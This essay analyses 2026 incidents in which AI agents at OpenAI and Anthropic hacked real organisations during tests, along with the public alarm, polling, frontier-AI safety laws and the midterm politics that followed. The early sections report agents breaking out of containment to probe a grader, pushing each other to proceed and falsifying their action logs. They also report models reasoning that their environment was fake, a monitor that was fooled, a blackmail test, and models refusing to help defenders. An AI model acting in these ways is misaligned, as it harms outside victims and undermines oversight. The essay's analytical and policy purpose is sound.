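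The agents were trying to cheat. They had already worked out the secret data without breaking into anything, but they thought the grader would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but took part anyway. When one of them hesitated, another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale.

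Hugging Face noticed a break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. By July 19, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a security alert led the company to investigate. OpenAI connected the two break-ins the next day and disclosed both on July 21. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer had written a memo about the danger, but nobody had warned the operators.

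The independent investigation had limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that a concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about the report. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent a story this embarrassing, and Hugging Face had itself detected the intrusion.

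### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the exercises.

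In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real one and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped when it identified the company as real.

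Anthropic at first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In its follow-up assessment, it reports widening the search to about 481 million transcripts and confirming a fourth incident, from January. Its researchers also reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the behavior as misalignment, a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

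Only about one run in 23,500 went wrong in this way (six of 141,006), but most runs probably gave the model no opportunity to do so. When Anthropic rebuilt a situation like the one Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the rebuilt environment was a simulation and the newer models' output identified it as one before they acted.

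### A loss of control, or a badly built test

Many security experts thought the companies had been careless. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, blaming "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Both companies had relaxed their models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the models were still trying to complete their exercises. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University suggested in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that OpenAI could have had a second AI system watch the agents' output for anything unexpected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain, since the same partner built all four of the exercises that went wrong at Anthropic.

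Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a faulty exercise, but that doesn't explain everything they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions. OpenAI's agents got out on their own by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

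Others took the events as a warning about far more capable systems. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the three outside investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also used, and adds that it might be the last.

Both views can be right, because weak containment and agents that try to escape are different problems. OpenAI failed to contain its agents for about 11 days, and for most of that time it didn't know. Once it noticed, it began shutting the runs down. The loss of containment was serious but temporary, and people could still stop the agents.

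The models were only trying to finish their tasks, which isn't very comforting, because chasing a score by means nobody intended is one of the failures alignment researchers fear. OpenAI's agents did that. Kok Tin Gan, a security executive quoted in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), said that anyone who gives an AI a goal and lets it choose the method shouldn't be surprised when it goes out of bounds.

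The incidents are good evidence that current models will sometimes break rules they appear to understand, and that a leading company can miss it for days. They are much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a far more capable system that had a reason to resist, and they can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

### The resignation that reached millions

The biggest AI alarm of 2026 began with a resignation, even though an AI system breaking out of its confines ought to be the failure most likely to catch the public's attention. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the warning drew 142 million views on X. One person can account for many views, but the audience was still enormous.

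Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control.

Hardly any of this was new. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI would cause extinction, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 had given comparable figures for extinction or a similar disaster. The thalidomide story had also been in print for months before it became a scandal, and both stories drew wide attention when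 reporters could attach them to a particular person.

People also understood the number differently as it spread. Researchers inside a laboratory often say 10% to mean that nobody knows and the worst case is plausible, but most other people hear a measured failure rate. Hubinger's estimate was a personal judgment that no experiment could have produced. The public's reaction was still understandable, because he was responsible for preventing the disaster and 10% was his honest guess.

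Within days Amodei published an essay that urged the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Politicians responded even faster. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

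President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage, and that 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. But people may disapprove for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### A small movement in the polls

If the alarm changed many minds, it should show up in a question that a pollster asked both before and after. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) has one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll covered 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points. A comparison of two polls has a larger margin than either alone. If the August poll was about as precise,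 the margin for the change is:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The 3-point rise is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. The "new high" headline was accurate, but the series began only in March.

Public opinion could still shift. Only 11% of respondents saw a positive impact, and half were unsure or gave no answer. Many of that half must have heard the news, since 69% of all respondents said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

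The timing of other polls helps to roughly separate the incidents' effect on opinion from that of the warnings. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a survey from August, after the break-ins but before Coxon's resignation. The table lists it alongside the Reuters/Ipsos question and the Quinnipiac question about harm in daily life.

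| Answer | Before | After | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Mainly the extinction warnings |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | The break-ins and the warnings |
| I am angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 | The break-ins, and well over a year of other news |

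Anger grew by 11 points, but over such a long period that the break-ins may have had little to do with it. Worry was growing before the break-ins. In December 2025, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the break-ins, and none shows a large jump after the warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, has a more dramatic title. It found a wide gap between the parties, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

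Two other September polls measured fear of AI itself more directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's figure for autonomous agents was lower, about a third, but its question made people choose between autonomous agents and human misuse of AI.

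Politico's poll of more than 2,000 adults found that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's held this view. Landymore describes this majority as "terrified", which is a stretch because the question was about likelihood, not fear. Seventeen percent of Americans were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and 22% thought the risk was very small or absent.

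The same poll found that 48% wanted to pause AI development. This doesn't look like panic, because earlier polls had found more support for a pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, reported that just under two thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. In 2023 YouGov had found about 60% in favor of a six-month pause. The wording differed each time, and "until safety is proven" makes a pause sound more reasonable. Still, if the September alarm had pushed millions of people toward drastic measures, support for a pause would probably have shown some sign of rising.

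The alarm probably drew people's attention to AI more than it changed their opinions. In the spring, most voters who expected extinction had not listed AI among their two most important issues. Greater attention to an issue can matter more to politicians than a change of opinion, especially with an election two months away.

### Companies that warn about their own products

Some critics think the fear of extinction is itself the moral panic. In Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, the argument begins with a puzzle for Cohen's theory. In the classic case, respectable people condemn a weak group. Here the executives and chief scientists of the most powerful AI companies are warning everybody about their own products. Luccioni and LaCroix call this an inversion of the usual panic and offer an explanation in several parts:

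- A company that says its product could destroy civilization is also saying that the product is immensely powerful, which attracts investors.
- Fear can justify licenses and expensive safety rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't.
- While people argue about a hypothetical disaster, they pay less attention to present harms such as pollution, surveillance and the use of artists' work without consent.
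- Talk of "rogue" AI makes the technology sound like an independent agent, so the people who built it escape blame. Luccioni and LaCroix cite the Hugging Face attack, which in their view people treated as a quirk of the models when it was a failure of corporate security.

Each of these points has some merit. Coxon's warning and Hubinger's reply came weeks before a planned sale of Anthropic shares that could value the company at $2 trillion, and some people took Hubinger's post for calculated marketing. In Politico's poll, 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Amodei's proposal that the leading companies slow down together could also protect their lead over everyone else, whatever his motives.

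The argument about blame fits the summer's events less well. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the incident in a note as one in which agents accessed the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, but they leave out the break-in. If companies wanted to hide their own mistakes behind talk of rogue machines, we would expect Anthropic to have blamed the model first. Instead, it first blamed operations and only later the model. OpenAI also admitted that it had missed early signs. A company can be responsible for poor security and have a misaligned model at the same time.

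If the warnings are marketing, they are working badly. Axios says the AI laboratories are in "full panic" about public hostility and fear that both parties will rush to slow or stop AI. A product that Congress wants to ban usually puts investors off, even if its power appeals to them.

Luccioni and LaCroix draw on *Policing the Crisis*, and their argument also has the problem that Waddington found in that book. They say the panic far exceeds the objective harm, but they don't say how much concern would be proportionate. How much concern extinction warrants depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

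### Do warnings distract people?

The claim about distraction is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

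Worrying more about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about others. This agrees with the Clearer Thinking study, where people who worried about one danger tended to worry about others too. The Associated Press poll, published a month after Coxon's resignation, also gave no sign that fear of losing control of AI had reduced concern for workers.

The experiments don't settle the whole argument, however. Reading a few headlines in a survey differs greatly from months of news coverage, and Luccioni and LaCroix are at least as worried about institutions as about individuals. Newspapers have limited space and Senate committees can hold only so many hearings, so a senator who spends a week on superintelligence might otherwise have spent it on power bills. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, but the spread of local rules on data centers in 2026 shows that fear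 of extinction hasn't stopped people from acting on more immediate problems.

### Warnings that cost something

Like the biologists who called for a pause in 1974, some of the people warning about AI had something to lose. Coxon left a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Marketing can't explain these decisions, and many of the academics who gave high estimates in the researchers' survey had no AI company to promote.

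Lois Gibbs's sincerity about Love Canal didn't make her right, and people who spend every day among colleagues with the same fear can talk each other into higher estimates of the risk. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate therefore deserves more weight, and there is now a fair amount of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the report two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

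The companies supplied much of that evidence, and a reader might suspect them of cultivating fear. But Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute reported the same kind of behavior, and they had no such reason to exaggerate. The fear that AI systems will evade human control therefore has a factual basis that the fear of comic books never had, though whether this could lead to extinction is still a matter of judgment.

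### Mild demands and partial repairs

The break-ins did real but limited harm. Agents stole credentials and private data, and several organizations had to clean up their systems, but nobody was hurt. The extinction that Coxon and Hubinger warned about is still a forecast.

The public's response was proportionate to the incidents, and perhaps too mild. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Americans cared more about developing AI safely than about keeping a lead over other countries, by 73% to 23%. People can hold either view without believing that AI will cause human extinction. Those who feel almost certain of disaster are far more confident than the evidence justifies, and more confident than Hubinger.

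So far the companies have made most of the repairs. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests more strictly, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. Anthropic has set requirements for its testing partners. These measures address the containment failures well, but the underlying behavior is harder to fix. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, and its checks before release had not revealed the behavior. One type of monitor it tested afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated.

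Some safeguards can even hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack, it asked Anthropic's best public models for help, but they refused because their safety rules treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

It is too early to say what will last. METR has begun an independent investigation at Anthropic under an eight-week agreement that can be extended. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted most of their new precautions voluntarily and could drop them under commercial pressure unless the law prevents it.

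## Safety laws for frontier models, and whether public anger produced them

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their testing voluntarily after the summer's break-ins, but three states have made some safety measures compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models, including models that deceive their developers or evade control. Of all American laws, these come closest to addressing what alignment researchers fear. The alarm of 2026 contributed little to their passage, because legislators passed all three before the attack on Hugging Face, and two before most of the growth in public anger.

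### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. They must follow the framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who work on safety when they report serious dangers.

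The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

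The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, finds that New York uses the same definition and requires identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also created an office that can write further rules. Illinois used the same template but added yearly audits by an independent third party, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The European Union's AI Act, which covers much more than general-purpose models, goes further than any of them.

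| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
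| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for most duties | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for the Commission's powers |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million. Such a company takes in enough to cover California's maximum penalty every 26 minutes. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which no American state can do under these laws. The European rules presume that a model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A scientific panel can also flag dangerous models below the European threshold.

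### Which failures would come to light

California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is very nearly what alignment researchers worry about. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The first condition is sensible, since companies would otherwise have to report every successful adversarial test, but it also excludes most of the existing evidence that models can evade their monitors.

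SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Some agents falsified records, which might meet the deception clause, but OpenAI could argue that these small falsifications didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Even a mandatory report would have gone to a state office and been exempt from public records requests, and the law didn't require OpenAI to tell the public anything.

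The laws are even weaker against a model that deliberately does badly on tests for dangerous abilities. A company must summarize its own assessments, and if such a model misled it, the company would honestly report that the model was safe. The ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes the gradual loss of human influence, because that would not happen in a single incident. The laws would also miss a model that pursues high scores without threatening mass casualties.

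Illinois's audits would catch a company that promised a test and then skipped it. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor checks the developer's compliance. That is different from checking the model, so a company whose framework contains no good test for deception can pass its audit without running one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. The criticism is fair, because the law doesn't require audits. Still, before 2026 a developer could quietly abandon its published safety policy, and now it must follow the policy or publish a changed version with reasons. Developers must also assess internal models for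 the risk that they will circumvent oversight, so they at least have to explain how they look for that risk.

### A veto, an expert report and a thinner bill

California's law followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced and legislators passed in 2024. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required outside audits and a way to shut a dangerous model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give people "a false sense of security".

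Newsom then asked a group led by three prominent academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study the subject. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the next month to include their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The state Senate had already passed the bill 37–0 before he added the main disclosure duties, so that vote doesn't show support for them.

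An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) names the bill's sponsors as Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups. Labor unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it, and several business and technology associations opposed it or demanded changes. To meet the opposition's concerns, legislators made a series of cuts:

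- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They let companies keep risk assessments of internal models from the public.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

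The change to reportable incidents mattered within a year, since it may be why the law doesn't clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

The committee based its case on expert reports and laboratory tests, such as one in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. The law's findings cite the academics' report and testimony at hearings. They include public trust among the benefits of transparency but don't mention public demand for the law. Legislators don't usually cite polls in a statute, so the omission is only weak evidence that public opinion played no part.

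### New York copies California, and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to scale it back, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed the original bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it later. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity".

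She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they replaced much of the act's text with California's. The final version keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but omits an annual independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had listed among the act's duties.

Illinois restored the audit requirement. The bill passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in late May 2026, according to anintent, a blog that cites NBC News. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, by da Costa, notes that OpenAI backed the bill while industry trade groups opposed it. Filing in a third state adds little work for a company that must already write these documents for two, though the audits will be a new burden. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, two days before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes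 for one another.

### Did public unease make the votes safe?

Set beside the polls, the laws' dates don't fit a simple story in which angry voters forced legislators to act.

| Date | What happened to the laws | Public opinion around that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | A majority had backed a six-month pause in some AI development in 2023 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | In April, 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives |
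| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | In August, voters split evenly over having a data center nearby |
| March 2026 | Hochul signs the weaker RAISE Act | 55% expect more harm than good |
| May 2026 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315 | About 70% oppose a data center nearby |

The strongest of these bills, SB 1047, passed the legislature before the backlash began. Small groups of specialists drafted it and its successors, academics supplied the reasoning, and New York and Illinois borrowed most of the wording. Public anger isn't needed to explain any of this.

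But broad, mild unease about AI probably helped the bills win votes. Americans already favored restraint in 2023, so a legislator who voted to require safety reports had little to fear from constituents. Near-unanimous votes are likely when a bill is popular and few people strongly oppose it.

Public unease did much less to protect the bills' contents. Newsom could veto SB 1047, and both governors could sign weaker laws, without obvious political consequences. In 1962 the thalidomide scandal revived a drug bill that senators had gutted, but no comparable scandal saved the audit requirements in California or New York. Hochul's record shows the difference that public attention makes. She scaled back the RAISE Act in March, but in July, when voters were furious about data centers, she paused state permits for large ones by executive order.

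Illinois is the best evidence that anger influenced these laws, since it passed the toughest of the three when public anger was highest. But it also had two tested laws to copy and the support of a leading developer. With only three states to compare, nobody can separate these causes.

Governments have put a small part of their AI effort into frontier models. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by states in 2025, the year governors signed SB 53 and the first version of the RAISE Act. By August 2026, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and towns restricting data centers.

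### An election about electricity bills

The midterm campaign of 2026 followed the same pattern. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, cite the tracking firm AdImpact's count of $173 million in general election spending on ads about data centers, $140 million of it by Democrats and $28 million by Republicans. Almost all the ads were negative, and AdImpact couldn't identify any that made an openly positive case for data centers. Over half the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

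The parties were much closer at first. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that they were nearly equal in spending on such ads in races for Congress and governor from January to August. Candidates of both parties complained about tax breaks and electricity bills.

No similar total exists for candidates' spending on ads about jobs or model safety. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races with ads on what it calls tech accountability. Its listed search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but none about unsafe models or lost jobs, so it could easily have missed ads on those subjects. Tech Oversight noted that some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but it found that most ads tied technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption.

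Model safety may have received little attention partly because the parties agree on it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptics) to 5 (AI boosters). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Candidates advertise where they differ from their opponents, so a subject the parties agree on makes a poor attack ad even if voters care about it.

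On November 3, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, as *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were AI boosters. That doesn't show that they lost because of their views on AI, since voters were also thinking about the economy and President Trump, and many Republicans who won may have been boosters too.

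Model safety did feature in one expensive race. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is very weak evidence of how voters regard the issue.

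Leading the Future got the result it wanted in that primary but did worse in November. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. The industry's money evidently couldn't overcome the public mood, but that mood was mainly about data centers and costs.

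### Congress and the power to override the states

The biggest threat to the three state laws is federal action. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Members of Congress have since tried to combine an override of state laws with national safety rules.

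In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required audits of leading developers twice a year, more often than Illinois requires. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats within hours or days. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. So a federal bill can contain stronger checks on frontier models than any state has and still fail because it would suspend other state laws.

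Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the bill's requirements. The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but its main ideas were already in the June draft. If it passes, the attack may have opened a policy window for an existing proposal.

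In September, Senate negotiators went further than the three state laws, none of which includes a power to stop a release. Their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). News of the draft came within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, too soon for the alarm about extinction to have inspired much of it, though the alarm may have made senators more willing to support it.

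For now the federal government relies on voluntary review of new models before release. In August five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

Voters who want something done about AI may not notice if Congress replaces three state laws with a weaker national one. States can also spare companies duplicate paperwork without Congress overriding their laws. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, provided the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.
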